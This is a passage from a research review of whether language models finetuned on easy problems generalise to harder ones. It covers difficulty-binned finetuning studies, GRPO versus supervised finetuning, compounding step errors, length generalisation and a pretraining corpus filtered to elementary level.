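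Not all of the four benchmarks they discuss individually show this pattern. It is clearest on MMLU-Pro, where Qwen2.5 14B, trained on the easiest bin, did well on the neighbouring easy bins but quickly got worse from bin 5 upwards. On BBH, models trained on the hardest bins did worse than zero-shot on easier questions. On ARC, there was almost no gain anywhere, even between neighbouring bins. On GSM8K, the Qwen models showed moderate transfer across difficulty levels, while the Llama models showed none for most bins.

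We can learn little from ARC about whether gains fade, because there was hardly any gain to begin with. Kordi and colleagues argue that the limits on transfer come from the data rather than the model, because the patterns are similar across model families and sizes. The GSM8K evidence fits poorly with this conclusion, because results differed between the two families even though the questions and bins were the same.

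### How much can a bin of 76 questions show?

The leaderboard results used to estimate difficulty cover only test questions, so the training bins come from the benchmarks' test sets, and several bins are very small. The last column of this table gives a rough standard error of the difference, √(0.2/n) for a bin of n questions, to show how much a cell could vary by chance. This assumes that finetuning changes the result on a fifth of the questions, half from wrong to right and half from right to wrong.

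| Benchmark | Questions | Per bin | Standard error of one cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 756 | about 76 | 5.1 points |
| ARC | 1,170 | 117 | 4.1 points |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | about 132 | 3.9 points |
| MATH | 1,324 | about 132 | 3.9 points |
| BBH | 5,250 | 525 | 2.0 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | about 1,203 | 1.3 points |

A 4-point loss on GSM8K in a single cell could easily be noise. A consistent trend across many cells is better evidence, but the nine cells in each row come from the same finetuned model, so one unlucky training run can lower the whole row.

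Small bins also give the model little to learn from. Kordi and colleagues tried two more benchmarks, IFEval (following instructions) and GPQA-Extended, but left them out of their main results because bins of fewer than 55 examples produced no meaningful learning. MuSR's bins are only slightly larger. Multiple-choice questions provide even less training signal than their number suggests. The sample answers in the paper for ARC and MMLU-Pro are single letters, so an ARC bin may offer little more than 117 letters to train on. An instruction-tuned model can already answer with a letter, which could be why ARC scores barely changed.

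This objection doesn't apply to MMLU-Pro, because its bins have about 1,200 questions each, several times the 160 that Hase and colleagues used for their probes and QLoRA runs. The gain still faded with this many questions, so MMLU-Pro is the best evidence in the study.

### Why finetuning can make a model worse

Falling below zero-shot accuracy is a stronger result than failing to improve, because something in the finetuning must be making the model worse at hard questions. If easy examples were merely unhelpful, accuracy on hard questions should stay the same.

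A detail about MATH suggests a possible reason. When Kordi and colleagues finetuned on the dataset's own answers or solutions, every model scored significantly lower than it had zero-shot. They fixed this by having Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B each generate many solutions to every problem, then replacing the original solutions with correct generated ones. The Qwen and Llama models then each trained on text that resembled their own family's writing.

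The original MATH solutions were presumably correct, so the damage probably came from their style. An instruction-tuned model has already learned a way of working through problems, and a few hundred updates towards a terser style can disrupt it. Kordi and colleagues describe this fix only for MATH, but training on the short human-written solutions in GSM8K could cause similar damage. The model would then do worse on hard problems even if the difficulty gap had no effect.

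Damage of this kind could also produce a band along the diagonal. Suppose finetuning lowers the model's score by 3 points on every bin because of style, but also raises it by 5 points on neighbouring bins and by 1 point on distant ones. The grid would show +2 near the diagonal and −2 far from it. Easy training would have helped a little with hard questions, but the loss from the new style would have hidden this.

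The limit on output length may also have affected the mathematics scores. Models could write at most 256 tokens per answer, or somewhat under 200 words. A model that writes long answers could hit the limit before reaching the answer to a long problem. Finetuning on short solutions would then raise its score on many bins without improving its mathematics, which might explain some of the transfer that the Qwen models showed on GSM8K.

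Accuracy on the easiest bins is already close to its maximum, so losses are more likely than gains. If a model already gets 97% of bin 0 right, it can gain at most 3 points but lose many more. This weakens the evidence about transfer from hard to easy questions, but it doesn't explain the weak transfer from easy to hard, since the hard bins have plenty of room for improvement.

The hardest multiple-choice questions are also the ones most models get wrong. A model trained only on these questions might learn to reject the option it would otherwise choose, which would hurt it on easy questions, where that option is right. That would fit the BBH losses, but nobody seems to have checked it.

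BBH and MMLU-Pro also mix very different kinds of question. The sample from BBH's bin 0 is a logic exercise, evaluating "( not True ) and True and False", while other BBH tasks test reading comprehension. If some tasks are mostly easy for models and others mostly hard, moving from bin 0 to bin 9 changes the mix of tasks as well as the difficulty. The same applies to academic subjects in MMLU-Pro. Hase and colleagues' comparison of third-grade science with college questions also had this weakness, so neither study cleanly separates a gap in difficulty from a change of subject.

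### Other results that favour matched or hard data

Ding and colleagues criticised Hase and colleagues for using coarse difficulty levels, and ran their own finetuning experiments with the continuous scores in Easy2Hard-Bench. According to Kordi and colleagues' summary, models did best when the training and test questions were about equally hard, and transfer weakened as the training questions got harder. That agrees with the band along the diagonal. It also suggests that the direction of the gap matters, because very hard questions were poor training data for questions of other difficulties. Ding and colleagues based difficulty on models' results, but they chose those models because they agreed with people. Their results are therefore some evidence that gains can fade even when the ranking isn't purely model-based.

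In *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems if They Can Solve Harder Ones?*, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied pairs of questions in which the harder one is built from the easier one, using both finetuning and worked examples in the prompt. A model is consistent if it can solve the easier question whenever it can solve the harder one. According to Kordi and colleagues, hard data improved consistency more than easy data did. This is compatible with the claim that easy data are nearly as good as hard data for hard questions, because a model could become more consistent by fixing careless mistakes on easy questions without changing its score on hard ones.

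The most emphatic case for hard data comes from reinforcement learning. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (Pikus, Tiwari and Ye, 2025) compared training on easy, medium, hard and random problems with a fixed budget. Training on the hardest 10%, which the starting model failed most often, gave gains of up to 47%, while training on easy problems gave 3% to 15%. Only the models trained on hard problems improved meaningfully on AIME 2025, a competition exam outside the training data.

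The explanation that Pikus and colleagues give depends on their training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). GRPO samples a group of answers to each problem, gives each answer a reward r, and calculates its advantage over the rest of the group:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If every answer in the group is right, they all have the same reward, no answer is better than the mean, and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens if every answer is wrong. For a group of G independent answers that each succeed with probability p, the chance of getting a mix of right and wrong answers is

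1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

With eight answers per group, a problem that the model solves half the time gives a useful group 99% of the time. At a success rate of 95%, the figure falls to 34%, and it keeps falling as the model improves. At a success rate of 10% it is 57%, but at 1% it is only 8%. So a good training problem for GRPO is one that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails, and a hard problem is of little use if the model almost never solves it.

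Supervised finetuning has no such requirement, because it supplies a correct answer whether or not the model could have found one. The result is therefore strong evidence about how to choose problems for GRPO, but much weaker evidence about whether easy labelled examples help a model answer hard questions.

Even with GRPO, training on hard problems doesn't always help. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) applied GRPO to models with 0.5 to 3 billion weights, using GSM8K and MATH. Training only on the easier problems matched the accuracy of training on the full dataset at every level of difficulty, with about 45% of the training steps. A possible explanation, based on the formula above, is that very small models may almost never solve the hardest MATH problems, so these problems add training time but hardly any signal.

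### Which competition problems finetuning can reach

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, studied how hard a problem a model can learn to solve through supervised finetuning. They started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a larger relative of the Qwen models above, and tested it on AIME 2024. They sorted the exam's 30 questions into four difficulty tiers by comparing the original model's results with those of models given small or very large amounts of further training.

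Before finetuning, the model got more than half of its attempts right on the easy tier but only about 10% on the medium tier. Finetuning it on roughly 1,000 long solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length and check its own work, raised its accuracy on the medium tier to around 90%. The subject of the training problems made little difference. Solutions to algebra, calculus and geometry problems and to logic puzzles all worked, provided there were at least about 500 and they were long enough. Shorter solutions and solutions from a Gemini model worked less well.

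On the hard tier, the small finetuning sets brought accuracy to only about 25%. Sun, Zhou and colleagues then varied the size of the set from 50 to 20,000 solutions and included public models finetuned on about 114,000 and 1 million. Each doubling of the data added roughly the same number of points, until accuracy levelled off near 65%. A model trained with large-scale RL and one that could run Python code both did better. All the models compared, which date from early 2025 or before, struggled with the extremely hard tier, where problems call for an unconventional idea.

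To see what went wrong on the hard tier, they split two of its problems into steps. One asks for a length in a figure made of a triangle, a circle and two tangents. S1.1, a model finetuned on about 1,000 solutions, got the first three steps right in 100%, 100% and 87.5% of attempts, but the last in only 37.5%. Multiplying these gives a 33% chance of solving the whole problem, close to the 37.5% it actually scored. In the other problem, the model struggled with a long volume calculation. It could do most of what these problems required, but one unreliable step was enough to make the answer wrong.

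The jump from 10% to 90% comes partly from how the tiers were made, since the medium tier is largely questions that the finetuned models had solved. Each tier also has only a few questions. Still, finetuning on many different random sets of solutions brought the model to about 90% on the same questions, so the improvement is real.

This experiment bears on the results of Kordi and colleagues, although it didn't strictly test easy-to-hard generalisation, because the training problems weren't restricted to ones easier than the exam. An instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model can improve greatly on problems from other areas of mathematics after finetuning on a small set of examples, if they show a useful way of working. Answer letters can't show that, and short solutions may not either. Some of the weak transfer in the heatmaps may therefore reflect what the answers contained rather than how hard the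 questions were.

### Where the two designs differ

Hase and colleagues and Kordi and colleagues changed so many things at once that their results can't be compared directly:

| | Hase and colleagues | Kordi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Mostly base models, up to 70 billion weights or more | Instruction-tuned, 1 to 14 billion weights |
| Yardstick | Share of the gain from hard training | Gain over zero-shot |
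| Difficulty | Mostly human measures | IRT |
| Levels | Usually easy and hard, with the middle set aside | Ten bins |
| Training | Prompts, probes or light QLoRA | All weights, five epochs |

**Starting model.** A base model may gain a lot from easy examples just by seeing how to lay out an answer, and an instruction-tuned model would already have much of that gain before the experiment. This could plausibly explain why Kordi and colleagues found smaller gains, but they tested no base models to compare. Hase and colleagues tested a chat-finetuned Llama-2-70b and found that third-grade and college examples worked about equally well. They gave the model these examples in a prompt, so the result doesn't show what full finetuning would do to such a model.

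Some of the disagreement is only about how to measure success. Suppose a model gets 20% of bin 9 right zero-shot, 21% after training on bin 0 and 22% after training on bin 8. Kordi and colleagues would call the 1-point gain from bin 0 negligible, while the SGR would be about 50%. This may explain the disagreement on ARC, where training on any bin helped so little.

But for MMLU-Pro at least, the two studies would probably still disagree if they used the same measure. The heatmaps lack a model trained and tested on the same bin, but a model trained on bin 8 is a reasonable substitute when the test is bin 9. Dividing the gain from training on bin 0 by the gain from training on bin 8 would give something close to an SGR. If gains are largest near the diagonal and negative far from it, as Kordi and colleagues report, this ratio must be low or even negative at the widest gaps.

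Kordi and colleagues give most weight to whether a study uses human or item response theory (IRT) measures of difficulty, since the sets that humans label "easy" and "hard" may differ little in how hard they are for a model.

A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. If both kinds of difficulty are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.2, the hardest 30% of questions by the human measure would be only about 0.5 standard deviations harder for models, on average, than the easiest 30%. The top and bottom tenths of an IRT ranking would differ by about 3.5 standard deviations, or seven times as much.

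Hase and colleagues' GSM8K results fit this explanation. The number of steps in GSM8K problems tracks IRT difficulty better than most human measures do, and easy training recovered less of the gain there than on ARC or MMLU. However, the study's one model-based measure gave mixed results. The low correlations are well established, but their effect on transfer is still a conjecture. Testing it would require finetuning the same model on the same questions under both rankings, which neither study did.

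Dividing difficulty into ten levels rather than two lets a study compare much wider gaps, though it doesn't weaken transfer by itself. The evidence that wider gaps reduce the gain is better than the evidence for any other factor here. Kordi and colleagues found this reduction within a single design, with the model and training method held fixed. Hase and colleagues found a smaller decline when they replaced high-school examples with third-grade ones. Both studies also found useful transfer across narrow gaps, so they mostly agree on this point.

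The training method may be part of the reason. Five epochs of full finetuning on about a hundred questions can overwrite what a model learned in pretraining, while prompting with worked examples can't, because it doesn't change the weights. Hase and colleagues' results are mixed on whether heavier training transfers less well, since QLoRA had a lower SGR than prompting on MMLU but a higher one on ARC. They didn't try full finetuning, and Kordi and colleagues used only full finetuning, so neither study makes the most important comparison, between full finetuning and lighter methods.

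*Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that the best difficulty level for supervised finetuning depends on how much data there is. A result from 132 questions may therefore not hold for 10,000, whether it favours easy or hard data.

### A comparison that could settle it

The easiest useful experiment would keep Kordi and colleagues' bins and models but put questions from each bin in the prompt instead of finetuning on them. If examples from bin 0 helped with bin 9, full finetuning would probably be the cause of the losses at wide gaps. If they didn't, the training method would be a much less likely explanation.

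A fuller experiment would use a large pool such as MMLU-Pro, where many questions have a school or college label as well as an IRT score. It would rank the questions by label and by score, then draw easy, middle and hard sets of equal size from each ranking, with the same mix of subjects. It would train the base and instruction-tuned versions of one model on each set, using all three methods: worked examples, a light method such as QLoRA, and full finetuning. Two model versions, two rankings, three difficulty levels and three methods make 36 conditions, or 180 runs with five random samples of each.

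All of the models would take the same hard test, and the results would include the zero-shot score and the scores after easy and hard training, so that readers could calculate either measure. Training some models on easy questions with shuffled answers would also help. These questions would teach the format but not the content, so any gain on the hard test could not have come from learning the easy material.

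## Does the transfer hold when harder means more steps?

Training on easy examples worked less well on GSM8K, where harder problems have more steps, than on science questions. But each extra step is another chance for error, so accuracy would fall on longer problems even if the model had learned everything it needed from short ones. To judge whether training on short problems contributed to the decline, we first need to know how much of it comes from these extra chances for error.

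### How far accuracy should fall anyway

If a model gets each step right with probability p and its errors are independent, it solves an n-step problem with probability p^n. At p = 0.98, its accuracy falls from 82% on ten-step problems to 45% on forty-step problems, even though it is just as reliable at the fortieth step as at the first.

If a model's accuracy on n-step problems is A, its implied reliability per step is A^(1/n). As problems get longer, this number should stay roughly constant if errors are merely compounding, but drop beyond the training lengths if the model is failing to extrapolate. Suppose a model trains on problems of up to ten steps and gets 82% of the ten-step ones right. Compounding predicts 80% at eleven steps and 74% at fifteen, so it could not by itself explain an accuracy of 10% at eleven.

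The formula is only an approximation. A model that notices and corrects its mistakes will do better on long problems than p^n predicts. But later steps have to use results from further back in a longer text, so reliability can fall gradually for reasons unrelated to the training range. A slow decline in implied reliability is therefore hard to interpret, while a sudden drop just past the longest training examples is much easier to attribute to the training range.

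We can apply this roughly to GSM8K. With easy examples in its prompt, Llama-2-70b solved 68.3% of the easy problems and 23.7% of the hard ones. If a typical easy problem has 2.5 steps and a typical hard one has 7, the easy score implies that the model gets each step right about 86% of the time. Over 7 steps, that compounds to 34% accuracy on the hard problems, which would account for about three quarters of the drop.

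### Networks with no pretraining

In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained networks from scratch on easy puzzles and tested them on harder ones. In one task, the input is a string of 0s and 1s, and the network has to work out whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even at every position. The training strings had 32 digits and the test strings had 40 or 44.

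They compared feed-forward and recurrent networks. A feed-forward network passes its input through a fixed series of layers, each with its own weights. A recurrent network applies the same block of layers repeatedly, so researchers can run it for more rounds at test time than in training.

The feed-forward and recurrent networks both got more than 99% of new 32-digit strings right. If longer strings only gave them more chances to make an error, they would still get almost 99% right at 40 digits. Instead, the feed-forward networks got 22% to 25%, and recurrent networks of the same depth got 25% to 35%. Much deeper feed-forward networks, with up to 528 layers, reached 53% at best. But when the recurrent networks ran for extra rounds, they got more than 90% of the longer strings right without further training.

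Results on mazes were similar. Recurrent networks trained on 9-by-9 mazes with 20 rounds solved about half of the 13-by-13 mazes, and with five more rounds the best network solved over 70%. Extra rounds helped only modestly on chess, where the networks trained on puzzles rated below 1,385 and were tested on higher-rated ones.

Extra rounds can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In one maze, the network found the correct path, kept it for two rounds and then changed a few squares. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore took the answer from the round in which the network was most confident. Because training was unstable, they also kept only the digit-string networks that had reached 100% accuracy on their training data. *DART* (2026), a study of the same kind of network, attributes much of the remaining difficulty to the severe imbalance between valid and invalid solutions.

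So pretraining isn't necessary for every kind of easy-to-hard generalisation. These networks needed a procedure they could repeat and enough computation to repeat it. Like the feed-forward networks, an ordinary language model has a fixed number of layers, but it can do more computation by writing out intermediate steps.

### Writing out the steps

In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (2022), Anil and colleagues tested whether pretrained models benefit from writing intermediate steps in a "scratchpad" before answering. Models with up to about 100 billion weights generalised poorly from short finetuning problems to longer ones, with or without scratchpads. The finetuned models tended to learn patterns that work on short problems instead of following the steps in order.

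Putting a few worked scratchpads in the prompt dramatically improved results on long problems, and the method worked better in larger models. Also finetuning the prompted models had mixed effects. Anil and colleagues concluded that models can learn some skills better from a prompt than from finetuning, even with unlimited finetuning data. That fits the later disagreement between Hase and colleagues, who got their best-known results with prompts, and Kordi and colleagues, who finetuned all the weights.

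Dziri and colleagues were also pessimistic about finetuning in *Faith and Fate* (2023), which covers multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimisation problem. Without finetuning, ChatGPT got 55% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, and GPT-4 got 59%. Each problem takes nine single-digit multiplications and roughly as many additions, so getting each step right about 97% of the time would be enough to produce GPT-4's score. But when they finetuned GPT-3 on multiplication, it became nearly perfect at the sizes in its training data and failed almost completely at larger ones, which compounding errors can't explain.

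Newer experiments are more encouraging. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (Lin, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) used planning problems whose answer is the shortest time in which someone could finish a task. To mow a lawn, for instance, you get the mower out (5 minutes), check the fuel (5) and the parts (15), start it (5) and mow (60). The durations add up to 90 minutes, but you can do both checks at once, so the answer is 85.

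They measured complexity by drawing each problem as a graph, with steps as nodes and ordering constraints as edges, and counting both. They then trained Qwen2.5 models on 802 problems with a complexity of 14 or lower, using four methods:

- **Plain SFT:** the model trains on questions and final answers, with no reasoning.
- **Distillation:** it trains on correct solutions written by a larger reasoning model.
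- **STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner):** it trains on its own correct solutions, in repeated rounds.
- **GRPO:** the reinforcement learning method described earlier.

Every method except plain SFT improved accuracy on problems more complex than any in the training set, and GRPO generalised best. Plain SFT may have failed to do so because an answer such as "85 minutes" doesn't show the model how to compare the possible routes through a plan, while the other three methods reinforce written reasoning. This explanation is incomplete, since Anil and colleagues finetuned on written steps and still got poor results. The Qwen2.5 models were instruction-tuned and much newer, so they may already have had a better procedure to reinforce.

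Models generalised better to more complex problems than to a change in how problems were presented. When Lin and colleagues trained models on the same planning problems written as graphs or computer code, accuracy on the plain-English versions hardly improved and sometimes fell. One model trained on graphs just added up all the durations when given a problem in English.

### Separating the two kinds of decline

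Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, give accuracy at each depth, so we can calculate the implied reliability per step. They generated arithmetic word problems in which each step uses the result of the one before, trained models with GRPO on problems of 1 to 5 steps, and tested them on up to 18. These are the results for Llama 3.2 1B, with the implied reliability in brackets:

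| Steps | Zero-shot | After training on 1–5 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 62% (0.85) | 98% (0.99) |
| 5 | 39% (0.83) | 90% (0.98) |
| 6 | 16% (0.74) | 87% (0.98) |
| 7 | 27% (0.83) | 74% (0.96) |
| 8 | 18% (0.81) | 71% (0.96) |
| 9 | 17% (0.82) | 59% (0.94) |
| 10 | 5% (0.74) | 60% (0.95) |

Before training, per-step reliability stayed near 0.82, apart from dips at 6 and 10 steps, so compounding errors explain most of the decline in accuracy. Training on short problems made each step more reliable, and most of that improvement lasted to twice the training depth. Reliability did not drop sharply after five steps, but it did fall. If it had stayed at its five-step level, the model would have got about 81% of the ten-step problems right rather than 60%, so compounding does not explain all of the loss after training.

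Accuracy falls less in a larger model. After the same training, Llama 3.2 3B got 98% at five steps, 94% at ten and 87% on problems with 11 to 18 steps. If the per-step error rate implied by the five-step score stayed constant, accuracy at ten steps would be 96%.

In a second set of problems, the model must add up many quantities, with 2 to 10 in training and up to 19 in the test. GRPO raised Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy from 2% to 93% on problems with 11 quantities, and from 0% to 53% on those with 16 or more. GRPO probably did not teach the model to add, since before training it already solved 59% of the problems with up to six quantities. More likely, the model learned a dependable routine for keeping track of the quantities.

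SFT on written solutions did worse than GRPO. On the problems about totals and on puzzles about which characters are lying, it sometimes reduced accuracy on harder problems below the zero-shot level. Mordig and colleagues suggest that SFT makes a model memorise the structure of its training problems, while GRPO encourages it to search for a solution. The training text may also be a cause, because the SFT solutions came from a template while GRPO trains on the model's own writing. Kordi and colleagues had a similar problem with the original solutions in MATH.

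These problems were harder than the finetuning data, but the pretraining data probably contained arithmetic with more than five steps. Only experiments that control how many steps the pretraining problems have, such as those by Zhang, Neubig and Yue, can test a model on problems with more steps than any in its pretraining or finetuning data.

Mordig and colleagues mainly asked whether it helps to train on easy problems before harder ones, as a school curriculum does. They compared five schedules, including hard-to-easy and random order, and found no consistent difference. On ten-step problems, for example, Llama 3.2 1B got 60% after training in random order and 63% after training in easy-to-hard order. *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025) partly contradicts this, reporting that order can substantially change results in mathematics, but that no single order is always best. Stronger models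 on simpler tasks benefited from starting with easy problems, while weaker models, or models on harder tasks, often did better starting with hard ones.

The order of the training data mattered when Lin and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights. With the same number of training steps, the model solved 78% of the plain-English planning problems when it trained on graphs and then English, 70% when it trained only on English, and 43% when it trained on English and then graphs. The last result may partly reflect forgetting, since that model finished training on graphs but was tested in English.

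### Borrowing length from another task

A model that handles longer problems than those in its finetuning data may have learned to do so from other training. *Extrapolation by Association* (Cai, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training small models from scratch on related tasks at the same time, with short examples of one task and long examples of the others.

Cai and colleagues trained models to add numbers of no more than 16 digits. They also trained some of the models on two parts of addition, adding each pair of digits without carrying and marking where a carry occurs, with numbers of up to 32 digits. Models trained only on full addition failed beyond 16 digits. The best runs that included the two partial tasks could add numbers of up to roughly 32 digits. They found the same effect with text manipulation and mazes.

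Addition didn't improve beyond its training length when the companion task was just to copy the first of two long numbers, so long inputs alone weren't enough for transfer. The companion task's examples also had to be similar in length to the main task's, and transfer was best when they were between half and twice as long. Accuracy stayed low beyond 32 digits, where neither task had any training examples.

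The effect was also unreliable. Five runs that differed only in their initial weights gave noticeably different results. Within a single run, accuracy on numbers with 17 to 32 digits rose and fell sharply during training, even while accuracy on shorter numbers stayed high.

Cai and colleagues tested whether the tasks relied on the same parts of the model by looking at attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. Their small models had 36 heads, six in each of six layers. They replaced the output of one head at a time with its average over a batch of examples and measured how far accuracy fell on each task. A large fall means that the task relies on that head. This gave a map of 36 numbers for each task, and they compared the maps at different points in training. They also compared the heads' attention patterns on each task.

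The two tasks tended to rely on the same attention heads and use similar attention patterns at the points in training where addition came closest to matching its companion task on long inputs. On the text tasks, only the overlap in important heads tracked the transfer. For addition and the unrelated copying task, neither measure did. These results suggest that a model can reuse a procedure it learned on longer examples, but the evidence is only a correlation. A stronger test would prevent the tasks from sharing heads and check whether the transfer disappears.

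Pretraining may serve as the companion task. Cai and colleagues finetuned versions of SmolLM-360M, a small public language model, from several stages of its pretraining, between step 160,000 and step 2.56 million. They trained each version on short addition problems or short mazes and tested it on longer ones. Versions with more pretraining did better on the longer problems.

This is unusually direct evidence that pretraining helps a model generalise beyond the difficulty of its finetuning data, because only the amount of pretraining changed, not the model design or finetuning tasks. It is less clear what the model learned from pretraining. SmolLM's corpus includes text and code with long-range structure, which could have taught it general ways of tracking position, but Cai and colleagues examined shared heads only in the small models they had trained from scratch. They checked that the model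 couldn't already do the tasks. Its zero-shot accuracy on addition was near zero, and the symbols for maze positions were new to it. But the addition problems had their digits in reverse order, so a near-zero score doesn't prove that the model knew nothing useful about addition.

A model can also produce its own longer training examples. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, trained a model on short problems, had it answer slightly longer ones, added those answers to the training data and repeated the process. The model had to extrapolate only a little in each round. To stop errors building up from round to round, they discarded suspiciously short answers or kept only those on which several models agreed.

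This method took models from 10-digit to 100-digit addition, and starting from a pretrained model sped up the process on several tasks. The method trains on hard problems, but nobody has to label them. It needs a supply of problems that get harder in small steps and a filter that catches most mistakes. Both are easy to arrange for addition but much harder for college physics.

### When a longer chain hurts

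Writing out steps isn't always an advantage. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, finetuned pretrained models to judge whether statements in formal logic are true. They trained on statements with proofs up to the median length and tested on statements with longer proofs. Some models wrote out a proof before giving a verdict, while others gave the verdict immediately. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Coder, using the 7-billion-weight version for the pigeonhole problems and the 32-billion-weight version for the rest:

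| Type of statement | Verdict only | Proof, then verdict |
|---|---|---|
| General logic | 78.6% | 88.3% |
| "If–then" statements only | 34.8% | 76.4% |
| Is an item in a list? | 100% | 96.6% |
| Pigeonhole problems | 83.4% | 36.6% |

The first two sets are broad, with many different statements and fairly short proofs. The last two are narrower, and the pigeonhole problems, about fitting pigeons into a limited number of holes, have by far the longest proofs. Writing a proof helped on the broad sets and hurt on the narrow ones. Both kinds of model did well on new statements whose proofs were within the training lengths, so the difficulty came from the extra proof length.

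Compounding errors explain only part of the pigeonhole result. In 49% of cases, the proof-writing model reached its 32,000-token limit without giving a verdict. When it did finish, it was right about 72% of the time. The formula p^n doesn't account for failure to stop, which is a separate problem on long proofs.

The success of the verdict-only model is harder to interpret. Tong and colleagues built the 51,000 pigeonhole statements from just 36 sets of conditions by rearranging the brackets in every possible way. If versions of the same conditions appeared in both training and test data, the model could have recalled the verdict instead of working through the steps. Testing only on sets of conditions absent from the training data would rule this out. The result is therefore weak evidence that models reason better over many steps without writing anything, though it is good evidence that long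 written chains can break down.

Tong and colleagues also analysed a much simpler task, in which a one-layer model has to follow a chain of symbols to get the answer. To handle chains twice as long, a model that gave only the verdict needed to be about twice as wide, while one that wrote out the chain needed to be about four times as wide. Their explanation is that the symbol that matters is harder to pick out of a longer written chain. They don't claim that this explains the pigeonhole failures, where not stopping was a major problem.

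### Keeping each part short

A model may do better if it never has to handle the whole chain of steps at once. LongCoT, a 2026 benchmark, consists of long problems made of smaller ones. According to Zhang's post *A Mini Exercise on the Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis (RLMs on LongCoT)*, the benchmark's thesis is that models fail on the whole problem even though they can solve the parts separately. Leading models scored below 10% on LongCoT at the time.

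In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) propose storing a long input outside the model and having the model write code to inspect it, split it up and call itself on the pieces. This let models process inputs up to about a hundred times longer than their context windows.

Zhang and Khattab have since applied the idea to training. In a post on harnesses, the software that manages a model's inputs and outputs, they argue that a good harness can make an unfamiliar task look familiar. If every call to the model resembles a short training task, the model stays within the range it was trained on, however long the whole problem is. A model they trained this way on short tasks could handle tasks 8 to 32 times longer. Hurley (2026) reports in *Testing whether language model harnesses transfer the wrong strategy* that Ben Burtenshaw reproduced the transfer with Qwen3-4B, a small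 open model.

Errors still compound when a problem is split into short calls. If each step is 98% reliable, the chance of completing forty steps is 45%, even if no call contains more than five. But reliability per step can fall when the model works through everything in one chain. In Mordig and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3.2 1B's fell to about 91% on problems with 11 to 18 steps, and at that rate the chance of completing forty steps is only 2%. Short calls could avoid most of that loss. They are also easier to check and repeat individually, which could raise reliability further.

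The model still has to combine the pieces correctly, and a method it learned on one task might be wrong for another. Hurley looked for this problem and didn't find it, since the trained model double-counted items exactly as often as the untrained one. The accuracy results were too noisy to add much. On the same 13 pairs of problems, the measured difference was −0.077 (one pair) with one random seed and −0.462 (six pairs) with another.

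Models can also learn to split problems themselves. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, a model with 3 billion weights learned to divide a problem, solve each part in a separate context and return only the answer. It significantly outperformed leading general-purpose models on Boolean satisfiability, the task of finding true-or-false values that meet a set of logical conditions. These problems split naturally because fixing one value leaves a smaller problem of the same kind. Splitting should help much less with the hardest competition problems, where finding a useful split may be the main difficulty.

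## What happens when the pretraining data stop at a known level?

For most of the models in these experiments, outsiders can't check whether the pretraining data already covered the hard problems. A public corpus would only partly help, because the same worked solution can be worded in too many ways for a search to find them all. In the SmolLM experiment, the later versions of the model had processed more text of every kind, so the results can't show which text mattered.

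Researchers have built pretraining corpora with a known upper limit by filtering web pages by school grade, generating every problem themselves, or using only text from before 1931.

### Filtering the web down to fifth grade

To make LittleLearner's corpus, Li and colleagues started from FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages, and removed material above US fifth grade in five stages:

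1. They looked up the age at which people typically learn each word, and dropped any page where more than 5% of the words come after age 12.
2. They had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, label a sample of pages as elementary, middle-school, high-school or beyond, with ties going to the higher level. Labelling every page this way would have cost about $46 million.
3. They trained two cheaper classifiers on those labels, a very fast one for a first pass and a more accurate one for about 266 million of the remaining pages.
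4. They searched for advanced notation, such as exponents, roots and equations like 2x + 3 = 7, and dropped every page with a match.
5. They dropped pages containing words that are much more common in the rejected text than in the retained text.

They then pretrained LittleLearner on the filtered corpus. They also built the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, from that corpus alone. In the last phase of pretraining, about 9% of the text was mathematics and instruction data that Gemini had rewritten at an elementary level.

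They pretrained a control model of the same design and size on unfiltered FineWeb-Edu. According to the LittleLearner model card, the control also processed 88 billion tokens, so the main difference between the two models should be the level of the text.

The filter seems to have worked well, exposing LittleLearner to only a very small amount of material above fifth grade. On 460 passages from textbooks and school reading lists, it kept nothing above that level. On a separate collection of graded texts, it kept 2.5% of the 6,000 passages above the limit, but when Li and colleagues read these, they found only three with clearly advanced ideas: fractions, the exterior angles of polygons and negative temperatures. (US schools teach fractions before sixth grade, so the first may not count.) They also searched the finished corpus for 126 phrases such as "kinetic energy" and "Pythagorean theorem",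 and found at least one in 0.09% of passages. If those passages are of ordinary length, they add up to about 80 million tokens.

Because the filter was so strict, it also rejected about 65% of the textbook passages that really were elementary, and it tended to reject the more complex ones. Rejected passages had a median length of 205 words and averaged 22 words per sentence, compared with 115 and 13 for retained passages. LittleLearner therefore trained on shorter and plainer text as well as on more elementary ideas. A model trained on few long, complex passages might reason worse at every level, which would exaggerate the effect of the missing concepts. However, LittleLearner did about as well as the control on elementary problems, which suggests that this damage was limited.

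### Scores by school grade

The main mathematics test was MathCAMPS, a set of generated problems that each match one US school standard. LittleLearner kept up with the control on problems through fifth grade, then fell further behind as the grade level rose.

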